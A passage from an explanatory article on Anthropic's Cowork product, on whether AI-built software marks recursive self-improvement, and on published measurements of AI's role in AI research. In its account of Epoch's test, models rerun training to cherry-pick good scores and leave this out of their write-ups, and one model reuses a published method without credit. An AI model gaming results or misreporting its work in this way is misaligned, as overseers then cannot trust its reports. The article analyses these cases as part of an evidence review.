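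If the staff were right, the main drawback of using Claude to write Cowork in January would have appeared later, when people or other Claude instances had to change code that was hard to follow. A reviewer on launch day would not have noticed it. The staff's judgment is also uncertain, because Anthropic admits that they don't fully agree, and it sells the product they were judging.

Human engineers, whom Anthropic describes as among the best in the world at building such systems, wrote the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have missed about two-thirds of those bugs. It might well have missed the hole in Cowork's filter too, since a reviewer that checks whether code follows its rules can easily overlook a bad rule.

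### From January to September

Anthropic changed Cowork a great deal over the next eight months.

| Date in 2026 | Days after launch | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | 4 | Access for subscribers on the $20 Pro plan |
| 23 January | 11 | Access for Team and Enterprise plans |
| By 24 January | 12 or fewer | Deletion protection |
| 10 February | 29 | Windows version |
| 7 July | 176 | Web and mobile versions, in beta for Max subscribers |
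| 26 August | 226 | Built-in browser |
| 16 September | 247 | Merger with the ordinary Claude chat begins |

The January changes mostly opened the existing product to more people. The Windows version took more work but came out sooner than some expected. AI Central had written in late January that Anthropic planned it for the middle of the year.

Companies' security teams asked why the software that monitors employees' computers couldn't see what Claude was doing in Cowork. The virtual machine that confined Claude also blocked that software. Anthropic responded by letting administrators collect records of Claude's activity afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as watching live.

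Anthropic took almost six months to resolve Shipper's complaint about the desktop app. Until July, users had to leave Cowork open on their computers and lost track of a task when they walked away. *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile* (Dotson, 2026) describes how a user could now start a job on a laptop and answer Claude's questions from a phone. Scheduled jobs could also run while the computer was off, so a briefing set for 6 a.m. on Monday would be ready when the user got to work.

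The wait was about 17 times as long as the original build, though the team was doing other things in the meantime. The change was also harder than it looks, because in January the team had chosen to have Claude work on the user's own computer and had designed the product around that. To run jobs while that computer is off, Anthropic had to add a way for Claude to work somewhere else.

Dotson also reports on Anthropic's study of 1.2 million anonymized Cowork sessions from May. The largest category, at 33.4%, was business processes and operations, such as pulling scattered documents together into one report. This suggests people used Cowork for the office work Anthropic had in mind. But the study counted sessions whether or not Claude did the job well, so it is better evidence of demand than of quality.

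The August update gave Claude a browser of its own. In January, Claude had to work on websites through the Chrome extension, in the same browser where the user was logged in to email and other accounts. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*, the new browser opens in Cowork's side panel, needs no setup and gets nothing from the user's own browser unless the user chooses to share it. This separation should limit the damage from prompt injection, because a malicious web page can't make Claude use an account it isn't logged in to.

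Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* announced that Cowork and chat would merge, starting with the Pro and Max plans. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic brings Cowork directly inside Claude's chat interface*, the company said many customers hadn't known which tab to use for a given task. Claude now makes that choice for them. Claude Code remained a separate product.

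The merger was more likely a sign that the idea had worked than a retreat, even though the Cowork tab had lasted only eight months. People could now ask Claude questions and give it tasks in the same place, where most of Anthropic's customers already were. The confusion over tabs was still a flaw in the January design, and it is similar to Vo's complaint that Cowork didn't clearly suit either beginners or experts.

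The January version is the better evidence of what a team can make in ten days, and experienced users recommended it with reservations. The September product is poor evidence because Anthropic had spent another 247 days on it, with newer models and an unknown number of people. Much of what Anthropic later changed was design, including the separate tab, the reliance on the user's computer and the agent loop inside the virtual machine. By Rieseberg's account, people had made the design decisions.

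## The argument that the build was a step toward recursive self-improvement

Simon Smith, an executive vice president at the health marketing agency Klick Health, wrote on X that Claude Code had written all of Cowork and asked whether everyone could agree "that we're in at least somewhat of a recursive improvement loop here". VentureBeat quoted his post and described a feedback loop in which people use AI tools to build better AI tools. It said that if the claim about Claude Code's role was true, the build was one of the most visible examples yet of AI systems accelerating their own development.

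Alberto Romero, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, wrote that the loop, "however modest, is closed", but a few lines later asked whether it really was. He could believe that Claude had written all the code, but not that it had done all the work, such as realizing that people would want a tool like Cowork. He also called the build a "home game", because the engineers knew their tools and the codebase was presumably well organized. Claude might do worse on unfamiliar code in an unfamiliar field.

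Smith, Romero and VentureBeat were all outsiders. Neither Felix Rieseberg nor Boris Cherny mentioned self-improvement in the January remarks that reporters quoted.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In a 1965 paper, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that was far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that this machine could design an even better one. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

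Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes this passage and remarks that many people have since questioned the "unquestionably". Good's argument also starts from a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. It doesn't cover a system that writes code very well but is worse than its users at deciding what to write, which better describes Claude in January 2026.

People now usually call this process recursive self-improvement. In June 2026 Anthropic defined it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company wrote "We are not there yet" and said this outcome wasn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Cowork doesn't meet this definition, because people designed it and it is a product that runs on Claude, not a successor to Claude.

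Some people use the term more loosely. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. Cowork could count as an early sign in that sense, but so could much of the routine work at any company that uses a coding agent to build AI products. Yudkowsky also warns against confusing an intelligence explosion with a general speedup in technology, and a fast product launch is mainly evidence of a speedup.

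### Products, tools and models

Much of the disagreement about Cowork comes from using the word "loop" for three different things.

| Loop | What Claude helps to make | What improves | How far it has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product loop | Another product, such as Cowork | What customers can do with Claude | Cowork came out in January 2026 |
| Tool loop | Claude Code | The harness around the model | Claude had written about 90% of the code by January 2026, and all of it by June according to Cherny |
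| Model loop | The next Claude model | The model | Claude led none of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision |

Cowork is an example of the product loop, which is barely a loop. Claude Code helped make a different product but was no better afterwards. The loop closes only if the new product helps improve the tool that made it. This has happened in a small way, since Rieseberg now has Cowork read crash reports and start Claude Code sessions to fix the bugs.

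People have long used tools to improve other tools. In the 2008 post that opens his published debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky on self-improving AI, the economist Robin Hanson points out that these relationships can form cycles. For example, programmers often use a compiler to build the next version of the same compiler. Compilers have improved a great deal this way, but the process hasn't led to runaway self-improvement.

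The tool loop is closer to self-improvement, because a better Claude Code can help write a still better one. But it changes only the harness. Suppose Claude finishes 50% of a set of tasks, and a better search tool raises that to 60% because Claude finds the right files more often. Similar changes might bring it to 70%. If the other 30% require reasoning that the model can't do, Anthropic would have to train a better model to finish them.

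Only the model loop changes the model. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), Anthropic counts Claude as leading a piece of research and development when it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt, though people still supervise the work. Claude led none of this research and development in February, the month after Cowork's launch, and about a quarter of it six months later. People were therefore still leading model development when the team built Cowork, whatever Claude contributed to it.

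### How Cowork could lead to a better model

Cowork could still help improve Anthropic's models indirectly by earning money, saving staff time or teaching Anthropic something about how its models fail.

Cowork gives people a reason to pay for Claude, and Anthropic can spend the money on computing power to train the next model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls this a flywheel. He estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Anthropic's own revenue had been growing about tenfold a year.

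These numbers make the revenue route credible for Anthropic as a whole, but they don't separate out Cowork. The tenfold trend began before Cowork existed, so Cowork can't have caused most of it. Every customer's Cowork task also runs on chips that Anthropic could otherwise use for research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed reporting how AI labs allocate their compute. Such figures would help show how much of the company's growth goes into better models, but not how much of that money came from Cowork.

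Anthropic's staff use Cowork too, and an engineer who spends less time sorting bug reports has more time for other work. There is no published figure for how much time Cowork saves them. The fourfold gain that research staff estimated in March was for Claude Mythos Preview as a whole, and Cowork would account for only part of any such gain.

It is also unclear how much AI progress speeds up when staff work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the rate of progress this way would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed, or about fortyfold if the observed gain was fourfold. The piece's own estimate is that it would be enough for everyone to work about five times as fast. Both estimates concern the people who build the models, and time saved on expense reports would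 presumably matter less.

**Lessons from use.** Anthropic learned a lot from Cowork's users, and there is good evidence that these lessons improved the product. The company added deletion protection after a user lost files, and it kept adjusting the system prompt after the launch. The evidence that the lessons improved the model is much weaker. Rieseberg said that Anthropic trains its models on Cowork "a little bit", which may mean only that Claude practices using Cowork's tools during training. Still, this is the most direct of the three routes, because it doesn't depend on buying chips or on researchers having free time.

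### When a loop runs away

A loop can be real and still not amount to much. What matters is how large a further gain each gain produces.

Suppose an improvement to Claude saves Anthropic's staff 100 hours of work a month. They spend 10 of those hours improving Claude further, and each of those 10 hours saves two more hours a month. The first gain of 100 hours then leads to a second gain of 20. If the pattern continues, the 20 hours lead to 4, the 4 lead to 0.8, and the total approaches 125 hours a month.

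In general, let the first gain be *g*, and let each gain produce a further gain *r* times as large. The total is

total = *g* + *rg* + *r*²*g* + …

Everything after the first term is *r* times the whole series. If the series has a finite total *T*, then *T* = *g* + *rT*, which gives

*T* = *g* / (1 − *r*)

This holds when *r* is at least 0 and below 1. In the example, *r* is 0.2 and the total is 1.25*g*, so the loop adds a quarter to the original gain, with each successive gain shrinking toward zero. When *r* is 1 or more, the gains never shrink and the total grows without limit.

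| *r* | Total after three further rounds | Total in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25*g* | 1.25*g* |
| 0.5 | 1.88*g* | 2*g* |
| 0.9 | 3.44*g* | 10*g* |
| 1 | 4*g* | No limit |
| 1.1 | 4.64*g* | No limit |

The early rounds look similar on both sides of the threshold. After three rounds, a loop with *r* = 1.1 is only about a third ahead of one with *r* = 0.9, although only the second will eventually stop. An observer with data as rough as most productivity estimates could easily mistake one for the other.

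Yudkowsky illustrates the same threshold with a nuclear reactor, while warning that he isn't arguing by analogy. In a reactor, *r* corresponds to the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, that average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The reaction was that slow because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same average and no delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

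The formula leaves out the length of each round, which matters because a change to Claude Code can reach Anthropic's engineers within a day, while a new model takes months to train. A tool loop could go through dozens of rounds before the model loop finished one, but with a low *r* it would soon stop producing gains.

The formula also treats *r* as fixed, but in practice it would change. People tend to make the easiest improvements first, so later ones may take more work and achieve less. Yudkowsky calls the extreme version of this an "intelligence fizzle". A more capable model could raise *r* by finding improvements that earlier models had missed. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, said the key question is whether an increase in a system's intelligence allows an equal increase in the systems it designs, which in this formula would be an *r* of exactly 1.

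No one has published a value of *r* for Cowork. To estimate it, Anthropic would have to know how many hours Cowork saved the people who build Claude, how many of those hours they spent on improvements, and how much time those improvements saved. If they spent the hours answering email, *r* would be close to zero, however useful Cowork was to them. Most of Cowork's users don't work at Anthropic, so the time they save can help improve Claude only indirectly, through what they pay and what the company learns from them.

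### The case for calling it a step

The best argument for the claim is that the tool and method that produced Cowork also work for model development. This argument doesn't depend on Cowork itself improving any model. Much of building a model is ordinary engineering, such as writing code, setting up infrastructure and keeping training runs going. If a few people can describe what they want and have several instances of Claude build an office product, they can do the same with the software that trains Claude.

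Anthropic's June paper gives the example of a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that was causing the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two or three days. Claude worked out how to reach a goal the engineer had set, much as in Rieseberg's account of the Cowork build.

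Anthropic also argues that most progress in AI comes from this kind of work. Big ideas arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is right, Claude could greatly speed up AI development without having a big idea. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from a company describing its own research, and outsiders can't easily check how much of that research is routine.

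The other part of the case is that Claude has begun to suggest what to build. In June, Lichtenberg reported that Cherny said Claude Code was starting to find feature ideas by reading GitHub issues, Twitter and Slack. Cherny said he woke up on many mornings to pull requests that Claude had thought of and tested itself, with screenshots attached. He also said that another Claude writes the prompts in most Claude Code sessions. He called Claude Code potentially "the first product that actually just takes off", and said yes when asked whether the speed of all this worried him.

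If Cherny is right, the tool loop needed less from people in June than it had in January. But he was describing product features, and many of the ideas came from complaints and requests online. Claude may be good at turning a complaint into a working change without being able to tell which changes would produce a better model. Cherny also didn't say how many of these pull requests his team accepted, which makes it hard to judge how much the loop still relied on engineers to reject bad changes.

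### People chose the goal

Several of the best-known skeptics were responding to Anthropic's June paper, not the claims about Cowork. They include Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA; Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher; Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize; and Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes all four, but none of the quotes mentions Cowork. Most of their doubts apply more strongly to Cowork, since the June paper was at least about building models.

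Rao expected "a longer journey than Anthropic expects", and Brundage said he was "not that RSI pilled" compared with some others. Both quotations are opinions given without a reason. The article provides one by contrasting agents that carry out engineers' requests with agents that manage the whole effort themselves. The article isn't neutral, since it also calls a pause in AI research a bad idea, but the contrast is fair. Romero had made much the same point about Cowork in January.

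Anthropic partly agrees, saying that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals in both engineering and research. But it argues that progress would still speed up, because people who hand over everything except the choice of goals can direct far more work than before. This supports the claim that progress would accelerate, but not that Claude is improving itself, since the process would stop without people to choose the goals.

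### The model stayed the same

Cowork launched with Claude Opus 4.5, the same model its developers had used to build it. Even at his most enthusiastic, Romero conceded that Cowork might not be "improving recursively just yet". A defender could rightly reply that a better harness makes the whole agent more capable, and that the agent is what people use, so the tool loop deserves some attention. But Cowork's additions mainly made an existing agent easier and safer for office workers to use, and didn't make it better at writing the next version of itself.

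### Compute and data

Barnett objected that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way of recursive self-improvement. Cowork is a poor test of this, because the team didn't have to train a model. Amdahl's law limits the gain from faster programming much more in a project that requires training. If preparing a new model takes ten days of programming and 90 days of training on a fixed number of chips, cutting the programming to one day with Claude shortens the project only from 100 days to 91.

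Anthropic's June paper lists chips and electricity as possible reasons for progress to stall. Anthropic expects that even a fully automated lab would be limited by its supply of compute or by how quickly it found more efficient methods. The main reply to Barnett is that Claude could help find those methods. If Claude finds a way to train the same model with half the compute, a lab can do twice as much with the chips it has. Claude is already good at some narrow versions of that task, but the Cowork build didn't require it, so the build isn't evidence of how far such savings could go.

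### Anthropic gains from the story

Mollick saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the June paper. Others were harsher. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that the growing share of AI-written code showed the technology was helpful, but not that it had made "a great leap". He also doubted that Anthropic really wanted to slow down. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train".

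The timing looked suspicious because Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier. Fortune (2026) wrote that the company was urging an industrywide pause just as it prepared to sell shares. That somewhat overstates the request, since Anthropic asked for the option to pause. It said it would expect to slow down or stop if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Jack Clark, who co-wrote the paper, gave a different motive in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*. He said the best approach was to give people "a sense of what's coming", and Anthropic wanted to reach lawmakers early. The company has repeated that message since. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. In December its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that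 "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* an outside estimate that the company was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The warnings may well be sincere, but they don't seem to have slowed Anthropic's work so far.

The marketing objection is weaker against the January claim about Cowork, because Smith, Romero and VentureBeat, who called the build a loop, were not selling Claude. They may have been wrong to treat a claim about who wrote the code as evidence about what the code could do.

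## What has been measured of AI's part in building AI

Since January 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and several outside groups have published evidence on the model loop, in which a model helps to build its successor. Some gave an agent a small research task and scored the result, which can show what the agent does without help but not how much that speeds up a lab. Others measured how fast a lab's models were improving, but models can improve faster for many reasons besides help from AI.

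### Speeding up a training program

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In its June paper, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

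Anthropic warns in a footnote that these multiples depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that they don't represent a real-world training speedup. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code that trains Claude itself, so a 52-fold gain there is very unlikely. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative because it compares models on the same test. The comparison with a person is less exact because Anthropic doesn't say how long Claude worked, or how far a person could get in a month.

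### Supervising a stronger model

In April 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious experiment, in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80%, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

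The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, a low cost of about $22.50 an hour. Two people each working one 40-hour week would have put in 80 hours, a tenth as much.

Anthropic lists two caveats: people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result "didn't transfer cleanly" to production-scale models. The second caveat matters more for the model loop, because a method that works only on small models won't improve the next Claude. The poor transfer may mean that the agents partly fitted their method to this test, though plenty of methods that people invent also stop working at a larger scale.

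### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested research judgment more directly. It reviewed Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic then gave several Claude models only the work up to each of these points and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

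Opus 4.5, the model behind the Cowork build, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. With 129 moments, the margin of error on each figure is about eight percentage points either way. Opus 4.5's result therefore can't be distinguished from chance, and the improvement since then is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The researcher's moves at these moments were also unusually easy to improve on. As a check, Anthropic ran the test on 127 other moments when the researcher's move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

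The two results can give a rough idea of how Claude would do over a whole project. Let *d* be the share of decisions at which the researcher goes astray. If Claude wins 64% of those and 20% of the rest, its overall share of wins is

0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

If researchers go astray at one decision in five, Claude wins about 29% of the time. Claude would win half the time only if they went astray at about 68% of decisions, and Anthropic's researchers are presumably better than that. The calculation ignores decisions that were neither detours nor strong moves, but it shows why 64% doesn't mean Claude has better judgment than the people it works with.

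Another problem is that the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody had tried Claude's suggestion, so the judge was comparing a known failure with an untested idea. Anthropic's description of the result as "an early signal" seems about right.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task, in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, which human researchers had recently published. The agents had never seen SDPO.

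In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and learns from its score. If the model writes a program that crashes, a score of zero doesn't show which line was wrong, but the error message often does. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, a method that turns such messages into a much more detailed training signal.

Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to beat a strong existing method, giving each model 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip) and no internet access. By a generous count, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the gain that another method, SDPO, makes over the existing one. But Sol's technique made training much slower, and at similar training times the figure fell to 15%. The longer version of the study, Owen (2026), also titled *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, puts Fable 5 at 2%, effectively no improvement. If the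 existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, Sol's technique would score 51.5 at similar training times, and Fable 5's would score 50.2.

Both models reported better results than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and kept the good ones. If a useless technique has scores that typically vary by one point around 50, the best of ten runs will be about 51.5 on average, which in the example above is as large as Sol's whole gain. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch excluded these gains from its scores, but finding them took close checking, which uses up some of the time that an AI researcher should save.

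The comparison is a little unfair to the models because SDPO is a published success, and its inventors may have tried several ideas that failed first. Many human researchers would also fail to match it with one attempt and 3,000 GPU-hours. The test shows that the two models could not match a good human result, but it doesn't show how they compare with an average researcher.

Owen and Bye also tested models that had already been exposed to the solution, SDPO. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 began to build it but stopped after several bad results, and Fable 5 did not match the original score even when given the paper, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

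Epoch adds that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. In a later Epoch study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Answering an open research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, let the agents choose the method and evidence as well. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about how a language model's personas are structured and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a table of data has changed so much that a model's predictions from it are no longer reliable. For each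 question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra computing for experiments and full web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6.

Reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the data paper a 1, both clear rejections. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the data paper, said the agent had tried a few warning signals without success and then made "a huge leap" in concluding that no usable signal existed.

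According to the agents' logs, the one in the personas project planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The one in the data project rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then kept to its negative conclusion, although 110 hours remained. Both agents could ask other AI systems for reviews, and those reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

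The engineering went much better. The agents repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in mainly to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who gave predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar setup with Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app by itself.

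Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading, and each had already answered the question in a different way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To check whether the harness or the model was to blame, they repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. The agent failed in much the same way, except that it spent its whole model budget in just over two days.

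They could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch's test. If so, Sol's 15% is the better guide to what models could do at the time.

### The drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss

If AI were already speeding up model development a great deal, models should be improving faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published a series of measurements that seems to show that they are. The measurements concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. A model's loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.51. The pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average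 over many tokens, and lower is better.

OpenAI's data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, that the models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, the probability that a model assigns to the right token rises by about 17% a year, compared with 2% before.

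The curve doesn't show how much of the drop was due to AI. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. In that forecast, he does not credit AI with the drop that has already happened. METR's sevenfold figure measures the trend, and it would be the same whether people or AI had found the improvements.

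One plausible explanation involves little help from AI. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also failed to scale up its pretraining in the two years before. On this account, a backlog of human ideas and a delayed increase in computing power arrived together.

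The earlier part of the curve fits that explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. After a flat stretch like that, catching up looks like a sudden acceleration. If the record runs from late 2022 to late 2026, the average fall is about 0.047 a year, roughly twice the early rate and less than a third of the recent one. The figure of seven is therefore a poor estimate of AI's contribution in 2026, though that contribution may still have been large.

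The measurements have weaknesses too. Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer known as thezvi, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact, and that OpenAI admits the test data are limited. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the drop. A bigger limitation is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Lorica cites GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI models that have roughly the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on a capabilities index.

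The mismatch has now reversed, since the loss has broken from its trend and is falling seven times as fast, while two broad capability indexes have stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggested explanation from 5 December, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. METR presents this as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual research.

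### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR does credit AI with most of Anthropic's own acceleration. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, studied internal data, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate is based on Anthropic's version of a capabilities index, where scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

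METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. On the simplest reading, the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.18, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.3.

METR calls its judgment of AI's share substantially uncertain, and outsiders can do little to check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers.

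*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts on LessWrong, offers another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. It points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the change. Anthropic's models began improving faster, by a similar amount, in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

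METR's findings don't settle this. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80% figure refers only to the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but a better training method could still be. METR's staff saw evidence that nostalgebraist hasn't seen, so their guess deserves more weight, but it is still a guess.

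Anthropic had been more cautious in public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Agents could keep improving at such tasks without getting much better at deciding which research is worth doing.

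### Carrying out research and choosing it

| Task | What people had set | AI's result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up training code | The goal, the code and the checks | About 52 times as fast | 4 times as fast in four to eight hours |
| Supervise a stronger model | The problem and the score | 97% of the gap | 23% of the gap |
| Choose a next step | The problem and the work so far | Better than the researcher in 64% of detours, but in about 20% of strong moves | The standard of comparison |
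| Invent a training method | The goal, the score and a method to beat | 15% and 2% of the gain | 100%, by definition |
| Answer an open question | The question | 2 and 1 out of 6 | No score |

AI did best when people had set both the goal and how to score it. An agent can then make a change, run the test, keep the change if the score improves, and repeat this hundreds of times without understanding why a change worked. In an open-ended project, it also has to work out whether a bad result means the idea is wrong or the experiment was too small. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study repeatedly assumed the idea was wrong.

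This helps explain why people describe the supervision project differently. Anthropic calls it open-ended because the agents designed their own experiments. Kirgis and colleagues list it among tasks that a program can score automatically. Both descriptions are accurate, but the agents probably relied heavily on the score to stay on course.

Epoch's test fits the pattern less well, because the agents did badly even though it also had a fixed score. Likely reasons are that each attempt required an expensive training run, chance could hide a small gain, and the existing method was already strong, so small adjustments weren't enough.

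Work on making AI programs faster shows a similar difference. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on LessWrong, describes an AI system that made part of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, more than 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who set the task said its strategy was like that of the best humans, "but executed better". The essay contrasts this with Muon, a training method from original human research in 2024. In a public contest, Muon cut the time to train a small language model by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The percentages are similar, but Muon was a new idea that people could use elsewhere.

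Cowork's developers also set the goal and left much of the execution to Claude. But they had no single score to measure how good an office product was, so they had to keep judging the results themselves.

OpenAI describes a similar division of work between AI and people. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

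Anthropic suspects that research taste is another ability that models will lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The rise from 51% to 64% modestly supports that view. The results from Epoch and from Kirgis and colleagues could also soon be out of date, since newer models have already replaced the ones they tested. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

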